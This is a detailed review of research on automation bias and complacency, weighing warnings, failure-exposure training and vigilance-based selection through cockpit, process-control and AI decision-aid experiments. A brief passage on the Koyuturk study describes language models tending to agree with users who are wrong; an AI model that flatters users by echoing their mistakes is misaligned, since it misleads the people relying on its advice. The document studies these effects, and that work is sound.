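# Training and selecting pilots against automation bias: warnings about automation errors and individual differences in vigilance

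## Automation bias and the two remedies proposed in 2000

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated aid's output instead of seeking and weighing information oneself. It occurs wherever people work with equipment that is usually right, including hospitals, nuclear power plants and, most famously, airliner cockpits, where computers plan routes, monitor the engines and alert the crew to problems. Such aids prevent many mistakes but make new ones possible, because a person who has stopped checking will miss problems the aid fails to detect and follow it when it is wrong. In March 2000, Aviation Today reported two remedies that the psychologist Linda Skitka had suggested for pilots: pointing out the possible errors during training, and finding out whether some people are innately more vigilant than others.

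Skitka's final report on a research programme with NASA, *Automation*, divides the resulting mistakes into two kinds. An omission error is a failure to respond to a problem because the aid did not announce it. A commission error is following an aid's wrong advice even though other available information contradicts it. The second definition covers both people who never looked at the contradicting gauge and people who looked but believed the computer anyway. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, a 2026 article, calls the first case weak automation bias and the second strong. The distinction matters for any remedy because telling people to look at the gauge can help only in the weak case.

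The crash of a Northwest Airlines DC-9-82 at Detroit on August 16, 1987 is a cockpit example of omission, recounted in *The Relationship of Self-Efficacy and Complacency in Pilot-Automation Interaction* (Prinzel, 2002). The crew began the take-off without extending the flaps and slats, the movable surfaces that give a wing enough lift at low speed. A warning system should have alerted them, but it was not working. The taxi checklist would also have caught the mistake, but the crew did not use it. The aircraft rolled left and right as it left the ground and struck a light pole half a mile beyond the runway; 154 people died and one survived. The accident investigation found that the warning failed and that the crew skipped the checklist. It is a natural inference, but still an inference about their state of mind, that they skipped it because they were relying on the automation.

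Prinzel calls that state of mind complacency. In 1976, the coding manual of NASA's incident-reporting system defined complacency as self-satisfaction that may lead to "non-vigilance based on an unjustified assumption of satisfactory system state". Later researchers have tried to define it by behaviour instead of self-satisfaction. According to the 2019 paper *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, most definitions now agree on three elements: a person is monitoring an automated system, the person checks it less often than some norm requires, and performance suffers as a result. The norm is hard to set, because a pilot who checks a very reliable system only now and then, and is looking elsewhere when it fails, may have acted reasonably. Automation complacency here therefore means checking an automated function less often than its real failure rate warrants, and a missed failure is evidence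 of complacency but doesn't prove it.

Vigilance is the ability to keep detecting rare, unpredictable signals over a long period. The vigilance decrement is the decline in detection, or the slowing of responses, over that period. Skitka uses "vigilance decrement" more loosely, for any loss of watchfulness that comes with having an aid, whether or not it grows with time. The two kinds of decrement are easy to confuse, and her second proposal depends on how closely they are related.

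### The experiment behind the proposals

Skitka, Kathleen Mosier of San Francisco State University and Mark Burdick of NASA's Ames Research Center published the experiment in 1999. They tested whether people with an aid miss more than people without one when both face the same events. Eighty undergraduates each completed eight simulated flights, each lasting 8 minutes 20 seconds, on a desktop computer. Their most demanding task was tracking, in which they used a joystick to keep a moving circular target lined up with a symbol for their own aircraft. Meanwhile, a small square travelled across a map, and each time it passed a waypoint the participant had to press the button of the matching colour, as if radioing a position. Participants also watched a set of gauges. If one gauge entered its red zone, they had to press the button for that gauge; if three did so together, they had to press a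 reset button. A gauge returned to normal after ten seconds if the participant didn't respond.

Half the participants had an automated monitoring aid, a panel that announced events and recommended a response. The experimenters made it fail on 12 of 100 events. On six it gave no prompt when a response was due, and on the other six it gave a directive that the gauges or the map contradicted. The experimenters had told these participants that the aid could miss events or give faulty information and that all the other instruments were 100% accurate, so the participants knew to believe a gauge over the aid if the two conflicted.

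| Mean result per person | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Unannounced events missed, of 6 | 2.44 | 0.18 |
| False directives followed, of 6 | 3.92 | does not apply |
| Correct responses on the other 88 events | 83.03 | 71.85 |
| Correct responses on all 100 events | 88.67 | 83.68 |

The first row is the central result. People without an aid missed 3% of these events and people with one missed 41%, on a lenient score: any button press at all, even the wrong one, counted as noticing. (The discussion in Skitka's report puts the aided group's accuracy on these events at 65%. Its own mean implies 59%, and only 59% is consistent with the group's total score. The share of false directives that the group followed happens to be 65%, so this looks like a slip.)

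The aid still raised performance overall. With it, people gave about eleven more correct responses on the 88 events it handled properly and about six fewer on the twelve where it failed. At those rates, it would stop helping overall once it failed on roughly one event in five, assuming people behaved the same way with a worse aid, which they might not. Real cockpit systems fail far less often than that, so removing the aid is a poor cure. Short of redesigning the aid, the obvious place left to look for improvement is the person using it.

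The participants with an aid had certainly taken in the caution. Afterwards, all of them remembered that the gauges were accurate, and 37 of the 40 remembered that the aid was not perfect. Even the other three gave figures above zero when Skitka asked how often it had failed. On average, participants thought the aid announced events correctly 81% of the time and gave correct directives 82% of the time, when the true figure for both was 94%. Although they underestimated the aid and had perfectly accurate gauges in front of them, they still followed it into error about two times in three. Skitka had no aided group that went without the caution, so the experiment cannot show how much it helped. It may have prevented some errors, but it plainly did not prevent most of them.

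The questionnaire hints at another explanation. Participants who agreed that the aid let them off-load responsibility for the gauges and waypoints made more errors of both kinds, as did those who believed it made them more accurate. The correlations were 0.44 with omission errors and around 0.6 with commission errors. The answers came from 39 people after the flights, and someone who has just spent an hour following an aid might describe it that way whatever their original reason for following it. But the pattern fits the explanations that Aviation Today took from the researchers, none of which requires a belief that the aid is infallible: people prefer the least mental effort, they work less hard and feel less responsible when they share a task, and they treat the computer as an authority.

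Participants' estimates of how often the aid gave bad directives correlated negatively with both kinds of error. Skitka takes this to mean that those who thought the aid most reliable made the fewest errors, and calls the picture somewhat contradictory. If the labels in her table are right, however, people who thought the aid erred more often made fewer errors themselves, and there is no contradiction. That would be mildly encouraging for training that aims to change behaviour by changing beliefs.

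The participants were students earning course credit who flew for just over an hour and faced no consequences for their errors. Professional pilots have training and reasons to care that the students lacked. But the magazine's article describes pilots who shut down an engine in a simulator because of a false fire message, so the finding is not obviously limited to undergraduates.

### Complacency under steady reliability

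Skitka's comparison pools all eight flights, so it doesn't show whether her students began watchfully and then slackened. Complacency researchers had already studied how monitoring changes over time, though their first attempt found little sign of complacency. In 1989 Thackray and Touchstone had people work on a simulated air traffic control task for two hours with an aid that failed once early and once late. According to Prinzel, participants reacted slowly to the first failure and faster to the second, the opposite of what one would expect if they were growing complacent.

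Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, suspected that the earlier task had been too short and too simple. A pilot usually has other work besides watching the automation. They therefore tested 40 people, across two experiments, on three simultaneous tasks in four 30-minute sessions. Participants tracked a target and managed fuel by hand while an automated routine monitored a set of engine-style meters, and they had to catch whatever the routine missed.

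An earlier technical report by Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992), in *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, describes in detail what appears to be the main experiment, with 24 adults. Sixteen malfunctions occurred in every ten-minute block. For some participants, the routine consistently caught either 14 of the 16 (87.5%) or 9 of the 16 (56.25%). For the others, its reliability alternated between those two levels from block to block. The experimenters told everyone to concentrate on the tracking and the fuel, but also that the routine was not completely reliable and that they had to catch any malfunctions it missed.

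Both groups had detected malfunctions equally well when they did the job by hand. The gap between them was not statistically significant in the first automated block, but it was in all eleven later blocks. The variable-reliability group soon detected most failures, passing 80% after the fourth block, while the constant-reliability group stayed at a low level throughout. For the last twenty minutes the experimenters switched the routine off, leaving every malfunction to the human. The constant-reliability group improved but still did not catch up. Neither group did better than the other at tracking and fuel management, so the variable-reliability group had not detected more failures by neglecting those tasks.

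Surprisingly, the *level* of reliability made no significant difference. People whose routine missed seven malfunctions in every block did about as badly as people whose routine missed two, though with only 24 participants the experiment could easily have failed to detect a moderate difference. Parasuraman and colleagues explain the result with the psychologist Ellen Langer's idea of premature cognitive commitment, in which a person forms a view of a device when they first use it and becomes more fixed in that view each time they use it in the same conditions. On this account, people remain more open to revising their view when the automation's behaviour changes.

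The way the task handled missed failures probably matters too. A missed malfunction corrected itself after ten seconds, and participants got feedback during a block only when they responded correctly, so they had no sign that they had missed one. The high failure rate, seven in ten minutes, therefore exposed participants to automation failures only when they noticed them.

The second main finding by Parasuraman and colleagues in 1993 was that the effect depended on having other tasks to do. When monitoring the meters was the only task, people detected failures very efficiently, whether reliability was constant or variable. In 1997 Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman moved the automated task to the centre of the screen, and Prinzel reports that monitoring under constant reliability remained poor, so the problem does not seem to come simply from where people look.

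### What the two proposals need

Aviation Today paraphrases the proposals in three sentences near the end of its article. Skitka conceded that there were no quick and easy answers, but suggested that the most immediate action available was to point out potential errors during training. She added that personality differences might make some people innately more vigilant than others, and that this was an avenue for further research. The second proposal is only a conjecture, and the article gives no plan for carrying out either one.

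"Pointing out potential errors" could describe at least three kinds of training, and they rest on different assumptions about why people go wrong.

- A warning tells trainees in words that the aid can fail or that people over-rely on it. It assumes that they don't know this, or don't have it in mind at the right moment. The students in 1999 had already heard a general caution, so a useful warning would have to add something to it, for instance a description of the two errors and how they come about.
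- An order to verify leaves beliefs alone and prescribes an action: look up the independent information before accepting what the aid says. In their earlier studies Skitka's group had told participants that they *could* check the aid's directives. An order says that they *must*. It has an obvious gap, which is that a directive gives the trainee something to verify and a missing alert does not. To prevent omission errors the order has to be to keep scanning the instruments when nothing has happened.
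- Failure exposure makes the aid actually fail during training, so that trainees experience the error. It assumes that people learn how far to trust a device from its behaviour. The complacency experiment suggests a condition: the trainee has to find out that the failure occurred.

An instructor could reasonably do all three in one afternoon. But an airline could not learn from a combined trial which part had worked, and this matters because a warning takes a few minutes of a lecture, whereas staging convincing failures takes simulator time.

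Selection is the more demanding proposal, because it works only if four conditions all hold. The first is a stable trait, meaning a lasting difference in watchfulness between people. The article calls this trait innate, but an airline choosing among adults has no reason to care whether it came from genes or upbringing. The 1999 experiment shows a sign of real differences. Of the 39 people whose commission errors Skitka tabulated, one followed none of the six false directives and nine followed all six. If everyone had had the same 65% chance of following each one, about three people would have followed all six. So some participants were more inclined to follow the aid than others, at least for that hour. The experiment doesn't show whether the same people would have done so a month later, because tiredness, boredom or a decision to get the session over with would produce the same spread.

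The second condition is a test that applicants can take before they fly the aircraft and that gives much the same score when they retake it. The third is a link between that score and missed automation failures in particular. The two experiments give some reason to doubt this link. Skitka's unaided students missed almost nothing, and Parasuraman's participants monitored very well when monitoring was their only task. If nearly everyone can watch a gauge for an hour, an hour-long gauge-watching test will not identify the applicants who stop watching when a computer takes over. A longer or duller test might, but someone would have to show that it does.

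The last condition is that a new test must add to what existing tests predict. Selection tests are usually judged by predictive validity, the correlation between test scores and the later performance they are meant to predict. Airlines already choose pilots partly on aptitude tests, and general ability could easily contribute to good monitoring. A new vigilance test might therefore predict missed failures fairly well and still be useless, because the airline would have hired the same people without it.

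## Experiments that warn people about automation errors

*Automation bias and errors* (Skitka, 2000), published in an aviation psychology journal in the same year as the magazine article, tested the first proposal directly. It compared three ways of briefing people who were about to use an imperfect aid. Skitka's report to NASA describes the test in more detail.

This experiment used the same simulator as the 1999 one, with a joystick, map and gauges. It involved 144 students, 48 working alone and 96 in pairs. In each pair, one student flew and pressed all the buttons. The other helped watch the instruments while working through 75 multiplication problems, which stood in for a co-pilot's navigation and radio work. Each individual or pair completed four flights, during which the aid failed to announce six events and gave six false directives, twice as many failures per flight as in 1999.

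Skitka gave all three groups much the same caution that the students heard in 1999, so the experiment tested what a fuller briefing adds to it. One group heard that they could check the aid's directives against the instruments, and another heard that they had to. The third group got an order to check every directive, a warning that people tend to over-rely on automated aids, and an explanation of omission and commission errors.

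| Briefing, on top of the general caution | False directives followed, mean of 6 (standard deviation) | Share followed |
|---|---|---|
| You can check directives | 3.84 (1.61) | 64% |
| You must check directives | 3.31 (2.12) | 55% |
| Explanation of both errors, and you must check directives | 2.59 (1.72) | 43% |

Omission errors averaged 1.85 out of 6, and the briefing made no significant difference to them.

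### How much the explanation helped

The students who heard the explanation made 1.25 fewer commission errors than those who had the usual briefing, a reduction of about a third. This is 0.75 standard deviations, a large effect for a few sentences of instruction, but with only 32 individuals or pairs per briefing, the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.25 to 1.25 standard deviations. Students who had just heard what a commission error was, and had been ordered to check, still followed 43% of the false directives.

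The F value of 12.80 that Skitka reports for the effect of the briefing doesn't match the printed means and standard deviations. F is the variation between groups divided by the variation within them. Estimated from the printed figures, these are about 12.6 and 3.35, which gives an F of about 3.8. The 12.80 may be the variation between groups, printed in place of F. The full analysis included other factors, which can reduce the variation within groups, but they would have had to account for about 70% of it to produce an F of 12.80, and Skitka reports that none of them affected commission errors. The abstract of the journal version repeats the conclusion but doesn't give an F value.

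An F of 3.8 is still statistically significant (the threshold here is about 3.1), so the main result holds, but a narrower claim may not. Skitka reports that the explanation group did better than *both* other groups, on a test that allows for the number of comparisons. On the recalculated figures, two groups would need to differ by about 1.1 errors to pass that test. The explanation group differs by 1.25 from the group given the usual briefing, which passes, and by 0.72 from the group ordered to check, which doesn't. So the data support the claim that an explanation together with an order to check works better than telling people that they can check. They don't firmly show that the explanation added anything to the order, and no group heard the explanation without the order.

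The order produced no significant improvement by itself, but it may still help. Students who received it made about half an error fewer on average than those given the usual briefing, and an experiment of this size could easily miss a real effect that small. Their scores also varied more than any other group's, as would happen if some students obeyed the order and others didn't, though the variation could also be due to chance.

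Two other measures, adding a second person and displaying the word "Verify" with every directive, did not detectably reduce either kind of error. If students followed false directives only because they forgot to check them, a reminder at the moment of decision should have helped. But the word appeared with true and false directives alike, so it didn't indicate which ones to check, and students may soon have stopped noticing it.

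It is unclear how the explanation worked, because Skitka counted button presses and did not record where people looked. The students may have checked the gauges more often, or they may have checked just as often but been more willing to believe a gauge over the aid. The difference matters for course design, because the first change would counter what the previous section called weak automation bias and the second would counter the strong kind. The experiment also does not show how long the benefit lasts. The briefing named the errors that the experimenters would count, and the students flew after only a five-minute practice session, whereas a pilot might meet a false directive months after the lecture.

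### Why silence is harder to check

Unlike a false directive, an event the automation misses gives the student no cue about when or where to look. To catch it, the student has to keep scanning all the instruments, mostly finding nothing wrong, while also doing the tracking task. Knowing the definition of an omission error does not make that scanning any easier.

Wickens, Clegg and colleagues also treat the two failures separately in *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, linking incorrect advice to automation bias and missing advice to complacency. If the two have different causes, there is no particular reason to expect one briefing to fix both.

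The briefing in Skitka's experiment may also have emphasized one error more than the other. In her rationale for the experiment, she says the students were told how to prevent both errors, including by monitoring the system when the aid gives no prompt. But in describing the procedure, she mentions a firm order only about directives. The students may have been given a rule for handling false advice but only a description of the other error.

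The experiment found no effect on omissions, but it does not rule out a modest benefit. If the explanation had cut omissions by a third, as it cut commission errors, the average of 1.85 would have fallen by about 0.6. The students varied so widely that a comparison of two groups this size would detect such a fall only about one time in four. The experiment also did not test telling students to scan the instruments on a fixed schedule.

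*Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a 2010 review, concludes that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. If "prevent" means abolish, Skitka's results agree. If it means that instructions are useless, they disagree, at least for commission errors. (Her experiment used students, and the parallel study of airline crews gets its own treatment later.)

### Warnings to users of AI decision aids

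Later experiments have moved from gauges to software that makes recommendations, which users can check by reading the underlying material. In *Check the box!*, Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues (2023) asked people to shortlist job applicants using a dashboard that summarised the applicants' data and made a recommendation. Participants received information about the system in general, the errors it could make, or their own responsibility for the decision. The researchers also varied how heavily the dashboard condensed the data.

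Kupfer and colleagues based their predictions on the Elaboration Likelihood Model, a theory of persuasion. According to the model, people sometimes weigh the content of a message systematically and sometimes rely on shortcuts, such as trusting its source. The researchers expected both special briefings to encourage systematic thinking. People who had heard about system errors scored higher on measures of how intensively they checked the recommendations, and they also had a higher opinion of their own decisions. Information about responsibility did not increase checking.

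The result fills a gap left by Skitka because it shows that a warning changed how much participants checked. The evidence that checking led to better choices is weaker. Participants who checked more did select more suitable applicants, but this is only a correlation, and people who are careful or good at judging applicants might do both regardless of their briefing. A higher opinion of one's own decisions also doesn't show that they were better.

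The responsibility briefing failed even though, in the 1999 questionnaire, students who felt that they could off-load responsibility to the aid made more errors. This feeling may not have caused the errors, and the students may only have been describing them afterwards. Or responsibility may matter, but a paragraph about it doesn't make people responsible. The participants were in an experiment, and presumably nobody would hold them to account for a bad shortlist. Airline pilots already know that they answer for the flight, so they would probably learn even less from a reminder than Kupfer's participants did.

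Most users of AI systems get a much less detailed warning than either briefing, just a standing notice that the answer may be wrong. *The Transparency Trap* (2026) points out that AI systems attach the same disclaimer to many different kinds of answer, even though earlier research found that a warning's effect depends on its placement, prominence and wording. Like Skitka's "Verify" prompt, a notice that appears every time doesn't help users tell which answers are wrong.

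Notices of this kind also cannot address omission errors. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) includes a table of earlier experiments that classifies general warnings, disclaimers and explanations as measures based on the system's output. When the system misses a problem, it produces no output to which such a measure could be attached.

### Errors that remain after AI training

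*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial of 44 doctors, run in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. The doctors had far more preparation than Skitka's students. All had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically. Each then had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o alongside ordinary medical references. The recommendations were free of errors for half the doctors, but for the other half the researchers had inserted deliberate errors in three of the six. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70% of the participants in both groups consulted the chatbot.

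Three physicians who did not know which group each doctor belonged to graded the reasoning. Doctors given error-free advice scored 84.9% on average, and those given flawed advice scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The leading diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases with error-free advice and 76.1% with flawed advice.

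Those averages include the three cases in which both groups received sound advice. If the errors planted in the other three cases did not lower scores on these, the gap in the cases with errors must have been twice as large, at about 29 points. If the six cases were also about equally hard, the doctors still reached the right diagnosis in roughly six out of ten cases where the chatbot's advice was wrong. The wrong advice therefore lowered their accuracy despite twenty hours of teaching, but they did not follow it blindly.

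Akhtar (2025) specified in the trial's registration, *Trust or Verify?*, that all the doctors would complete the training beforehand. Because there was no untrained group, the trial cannot show whether doctors without the training would have done much worse with the same flawed advice or just as badly.

The gap probably overstates even the bias that remains after training. The comparison group received correct advice, which can raise a doctor's score. A doctor in the other group who spotted and ignored every planted error would still have lacked that help in three cases. Some of the gap could therefore come from the missing help, and only the rest from believing false advice. Separating the two effects would require another group with no chatbot, like the students who flew without an aid in 1999.

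A better trial would randomly assign doctors to receive the teaching or not, then give both groups the same flawed advice. Another randomised trial, *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, recruited 60 doctors who had also already had AI training. Meanwhile, courses are going ahead. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026) describes a pilot exercise in which second-year medical students heard a lecture on AI's capabilities and limitations before working with a chatbot.

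Training can also improve results by improving the automation's advice rather than by making people more sceptical of it. In *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy*, Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene (2026) studied the tendency of language models to agree with users who are wrong. Their 60 participants ranked items in survival tasks, first alone and then with an AI assistant, both before and after a lesson in prompting. The lesson was general for some participants and focused on this tendency to agree for others. After the lesson, the assistant repeated fewer of the participants' own mistakes, so its advice improved. Errors still spread through the conversations, though, and Koyuturk and colleagues conclude that such teaching may not be enough without changes to the systems.

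The clear improvement in the study was in the aid's advice, which changes with the question. A pilot can't get a better fire warning by phrasing a request more carefully, so the study is less encouraging for cockpit training than it first looks.

### The cost of rejecting correct advice

A warning could reduce commission errors simply by making people distrust everything the aid tells them. Because the aid is usually right, they would then also reject a lot of correct advice. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) did not test warnings, but it measured how often people overrode correct and wrong advice from an AI that was correct 75% of the time. Participants overrode correct advice in 20.8% of all trials and wrong advice in 9.7%, for a total of 30.5%. An override was thus more than twice as likely to introduce an error as to catch one.

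The experiment varied how the interface presented advice. This changed how readily participants accepted the advice but did not make them better at telling good advice from bad. In one condition, participants followed 77.4% of the correct advice and overrode 35.4% of the wrong advice. In another, they were more sceptical, following 67.8% of the correct advice and overriding 43.8% of the wrong advice. Per 100 pieces of advice, the more sceptical participants would reject about two more wrong pieces and about seven more correct ones.

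A warning that worked in this way would do net harm, and the harm would grow with the quality of the aid. Suppose an aid is right 99 times in 100, and rejecting correct advice is as harmful as following wrong advice. If a warning makes people reject one percentage point more of the correct advice, it must also make them reject 99 points more of the wrong advice to offset the harm. In a cockpit, the two mistakes are seldom equally harmful. Ignoring a real engine fire may be far worse than shutting down a healthy engine, and general distrust would then look even worse.

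People can avoid this trade-off when they can check independently whether the aid is right. In Skitka's simulator the gauges were always accurate, so a student who checked them could reject the false directives and still follow all the true ones. Checking took a moment's attention. This is a good reason to tell trainees which instrument to check, as well as warning them to be suspicious.

Skitka's account of the experiment gives only the students' omission and commission errors, not how often they ignored a correct directive, so it is unknown whether they responded in this way. A few such cases would have cancelled the benefit. If the four flights contained about 50 events, half as many as the eight flights in the 1999 study, the aid handled about 38 of them correctly. The explanation prevented an average of 1.25 commission errors per individual or pair, so ignoring two more of those 38 correct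 directives would have left them worse off than with the usual briefing.

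## Experiments that let trainees experience automation failures

Failure exposure lets trainees experience automation errors safely, while a briefing can only describe them. Psychologists at the Berlin Institute of Technology tested this in a series of experiments on one simulated task. They warned every participant that the aid could fail but exposed only some of them to failures, so any difference between the two groups is the effect of adding exposure to a warning.

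### The AutoCAMS task

AutoCAMS simulates a spacecraft's life-support system. Five subsystems keep cabin conditions such as oxygen, pressure and temperature within set limits. They run by themselves until something breaks, for instance when a valve leaks or a sensor gives false readings. The operator then has to notice the fault, identify its cause and order the right repair, which takes 60 seconds.

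When an automated aid detects a fault, it raises an alarm, diagnoses the cause and, in most versions, lists the steps for dealing with it. In some experiments the operator carries out those steps, and in others the aid does so once the operator confirms the diagnosis. A repair based on a wrong diagnosis doesn't work, and the operator has to control the damaged subsystem by hand until the right repair is complete.

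Operators can always check the aid against tank levels, flow rates and graphs of recent readings, but each of these stays hidden until the operator clicks on it and disappears after ten seconds. The computer logs every click, so the researchers know what each person looked at before making a decision, information that Skitka's simulator did not record.

The log provides two measures. The first is how thoroughly an operator verifies diagnoses. For each diagnosis, the researchers worked out in advance which readings would confirm or refute it, and they calculate the share of those readings that the operator opens before ordering the repair. The second is whether the operator watches for problems the aid might miss, as shown by clicks made while the aid reports no fault.

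Two side tasks compete for the operator's attention. The operator has to record a reading once a minute and click a symbol as fast as possible whenever it appears, which happens at unpredictable moments. The participants were engineering students. They were better prepared than Skitka's participants because they spent about four hours learning the system and diagnosing faults by themselves before using the aid.

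### Faults that the aid missed

In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (2008), Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey examined what happens when trainees experience an alarm that fails to go off. They recruited 24 students and excluded one who did not follow the instructions. They warned all the students that the diagnostic aid could fail and told them to cross-check it. The students then trained with the aid in three 20-minute units, with ten faults in total. The aid caught all ten faults for half the students and missed two for the other half.

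The researchers took care that nobody overlooked those two failures. Students had to write down each fault, and the experimenter told them after every unit how well they had done. This meets the condition suggested by the 1993 complacency experiment, in which people got no sign that they had missed a malfunction.

The test lasted 100 minutes and contained 14 faults. The aid handled the first nine correctly, missed the tenth, handled two more, missed the thirteenth and misdiagnosed the fourteenth. Students made an omission error if they did not switch the system to alarm mode themselves before a reading passed its outer limit.

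| Result | Warning and missed faults in training | Warning only |
|---|---|---|
| Readings opened per minute while the aid reported no fault | 19.1 | 14.4 |
| Omission errors at the first missed fault | 18.2% | 80% |
| Omission errors at the second missed fault | 18.2% | 22.2% |

The difference at the first missed fault is very large. The percentages fit 2 of 11 students and 8 of 10, which leaves out two of the 23, and Bahner and colleagues don't explain why. The omission probably doesn't matter much, because even if both students were in the warning-only group and noticed the fault, the comparison would be 2 of 11 against 8 of 12, which is still statistically significant (p is about .04). The difference in how often students opened readings is less certain because it only just passes the usual threshold for significance.

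By the second fault that the automation missed, the groups performed equally well. Bahner and colleagues attribute this to the first missed fault, which they think taught the students who had not experienced failures in training what the others had learned there. The thirteenth fault may also have been easier to notice than the tenth. The exposed students did equally well on both, which counts against that explanation, but a sample of eleven is too small to rule it out.

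If Bahner and colleagues are right, people learn from a missed alarm wherever it happens, and staging one in training lets them learn from it more safely. The students who had only been warned learned from a fault that most of them overlooked, which is why the first failure matters so much. Wickens and colleagues also focused on the first failure after a run of correct automation.

People do not always learn from automation failures, however. In Skitka's 1999 experiment, students followed most of the false directives even though their aid failed repeatedly. One plausible reason is that little happened when they made a mistake, whereas an AutoCAMS operator who accepts a wrong diagnosis finds out about a minute later, when the repair fails. The experiments differ in many other ways, so this comparison is only suggestive.

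### Protection against one kind of failure

The students who had experienced missed alarms watched more closely when the aid was silent, but they did not check its diagnoses more thoroughly; both groups opened about 60% of the relevant readings. When the aid misdiagnosed the fourteenth fault, 17 of the 23 students (74%) ordered the wrong repair, with these commission errors split almost evenly between the groups.

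That last comparison is weaker than it looks, because by the fourteenth fault even the students who had trained with a perfect aid had experienced two misses in the test. The experiment therefore compared people who had experienced two misses with people who had experienced four, and had no group that had experienced none. The checks on the first nine diagnoses are better evidence, because only one group had seen the aid fail by then. It is still striking that 74% accepted the aid's diagnosis when all of them had recently worked with an aid that missed faults.

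The group's first training experiment, with 24 people, had the opposite result. In that experiment, the aid gave false diagnoses during training. According to Bahner and colleagues' summary, people who had experienced these errors later verified diagnoses more thoroughly than people who had only heard that failures might occur. But they did not open more readings while the aid reported no fault.

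The two experiments together are more convincing than either one alone, because each kind of checking increased only when the matching failure had occurred in training. If a failure simply made people suspicious of the aid, both kinds should have increased in both experiments. If one of the measures were too crude to register any change, it should have shown none in either experiment. The samples were small, though, and the researchers had not planned the comparison of quiet periods in the first experiment. Bahner and colleagues also acknowledge a conflicting earlier finding by Muir and Moray, in which distrust spread from one function of a system to another.

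The pattern resembles Meyer's distinction between compliance and reliance in simple warning systems. Compliance means acting when a warning appears, and reliance means taking no precautions when none does. False alarms give people a reason to comply less, and missed alarms give them a reason to rely less. Researchers were still debating in 2008 whether compliance and reliance are independent, but the Berlin results suggest that something similar holds for aids that also diagnose.

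This implies that instructors need to stage a separate failure for each function of the aid, because a trainee who has learned to distrust one alarm may go on accepting everything else. That is manageable for an aid with two functions but much harder for an airliner, where dozens of automated functions can each fail in several ways.

Students who made an omission error were no more likely than the others to make a commission error. If larger samples showed the same result, no single test of watchfulness would help selectors identify people prone to both. With 23 students, however, the experiment could have detected only a strong link between the two errors.

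### One false diagnosis and its effect on later errors

Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey (*Misuse of automation*, 2010) tested whether experiencing a single false diagnosis would prevent a later commission error. The 88 student participants first practised with an aid that made no mistakes. The experimenters told them that the aid was highly but not perfectly reliable and that they should always cross-check its diagnoses.

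For half the students, the first diagnosis of the real session was false. Everyone then received either five correct diagnoses in half an hour or twenty in two hours, followed by a final false one. The experimenters had told all the students to expect five half-hour blocks, so nobody could guess when the session would end.

| Students who followed the final false diagnosis | After 5 correct diagnoses | After 20 correct diagnoses | Total |
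|---|---|---|---|
| With an earlier false diagnosis | 0 of 22 | 2 of 22 | 2 of 44 (4.5%) |
| Without one | 6 of 22 | 3 of 22 | 9 of 44 (20.4%) |

On these figures, one early failure reduced commission errors by more than three quarters, but the result depends on very few people. Reichenbach and colleagues report a chi-squared test with p below .03. With a continuity correction, a common adjustment for small counts, the same test gives a p of about .053, just above the usual .05 threshold, while Fisher's exact test gives about .049. If one more of the exposed students had made the error, even the uncorrected test would have given about .06. The finding still deserves some weight, because the first training experiment also found that false diagnoses made people more careful, but the reduction of three quarters should not be treated as a reliable estimate.

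The second of two experiments in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) is almost certainly this same study, so it adds no independent support. The sample has the same 65 men and 23 women, and the error counts and test statistics are identical.

### Looking without taking in

The first experiment in the 2012 paper raises a problem for any training that consists of telling people to check, although it did not test failure exposure. Of its 56 students, 14 diagnosed faults by hand and 42 used one of three versions of the aid. After 18 correct diagnoses, the aid gave a false one.

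Of the 42 students with an aid, 18 followed its wrong diagnosis. The fault was not especially difficult to identify, since 13 of the 14 students without an aid did so. Yet 11 of the 18 had opened every reading they needed to see that the diagnosis was wrong.

Judging by the timing of their clicks, students who rejected the false diagnosis spent longer on each reading than they had on earlier faults, presumably because something didn't fit. Students who accepted it spent the same time per reading as usual. They seem to have kept checking the readings out of routine, without noticing what they showed.

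The 2010 experiment examined this more directly. As soon as a student accepted or rejected the final diagnosis, the experimenters stopped the simulation and asked what the student had seen. Eleven students accepted the diagnosis, and six of them had not opened all the necessary readings. Of the five who had, three said that a nitrogen flow had been normal when it was much lower, and one could not recall how two readings compared. The fifth knew that the readings contradicted the aid but could not clearly explain why he had followed it. Among the 77 students who rejected the diagnosis, four failed to recall everything they had checked.

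Reichenbach and colleagues call this a looking-but-not-seeing effect. Faulty memory could also explain part of it. The three students who misreported the nitrogen flow gave the value that the aid's wrong diagnosis implied. They may have read the display correctly, accepted the diagnosis for some other reason, and later misremembered the reading as matching it. But the timing in the 2012 paper makes this less likely, because people who had noticed a contradiction would probably have paused over it.

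These errors do not fit neatly into either weak or strong automation bias. In the weak form, people do not look at the readings, and in the strong form they notice a contradictory reading but decide to believe the computer over it. The students looked at the readings but never registered the contradiction. Telling them to look would therefore have achieved nothing, and an instructor who marked trainees on whether they opened the right displays would have passed them. A better exercise might require trainees to state, before they open a display, what it should show if the diagnosis is right, but the Berlin group did not test that.

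Four students looked at the information without taking it in. At least two of them must have come from the group with no earlier failure, since only two students who had experienced a failure made the error. Experiencing failures may therefore help prevent this problem, but four students are too few to support a conclusion.

The Berlin experiments also show how much the error rate depends on details of the set-up. Among students who had never experienced a false diagnosis, 74% followed one in 2008, 43% in the first experiment of the 2012 paper, and 20% in 2010. All of these students had heard a warning and used much the same task. A trainer therefore couldn't judge a course by comparing its graduates with untrained people from another experiment.

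### How long the effect lasts

Reichenbach and colleagues followed two of their groups through two hours of work and asked them before each half-hour block how much they trusted the aid. One early failure made trust fall sharply. It recovered slowly, taking about twenty correct diagnoses to make up for a single false one.

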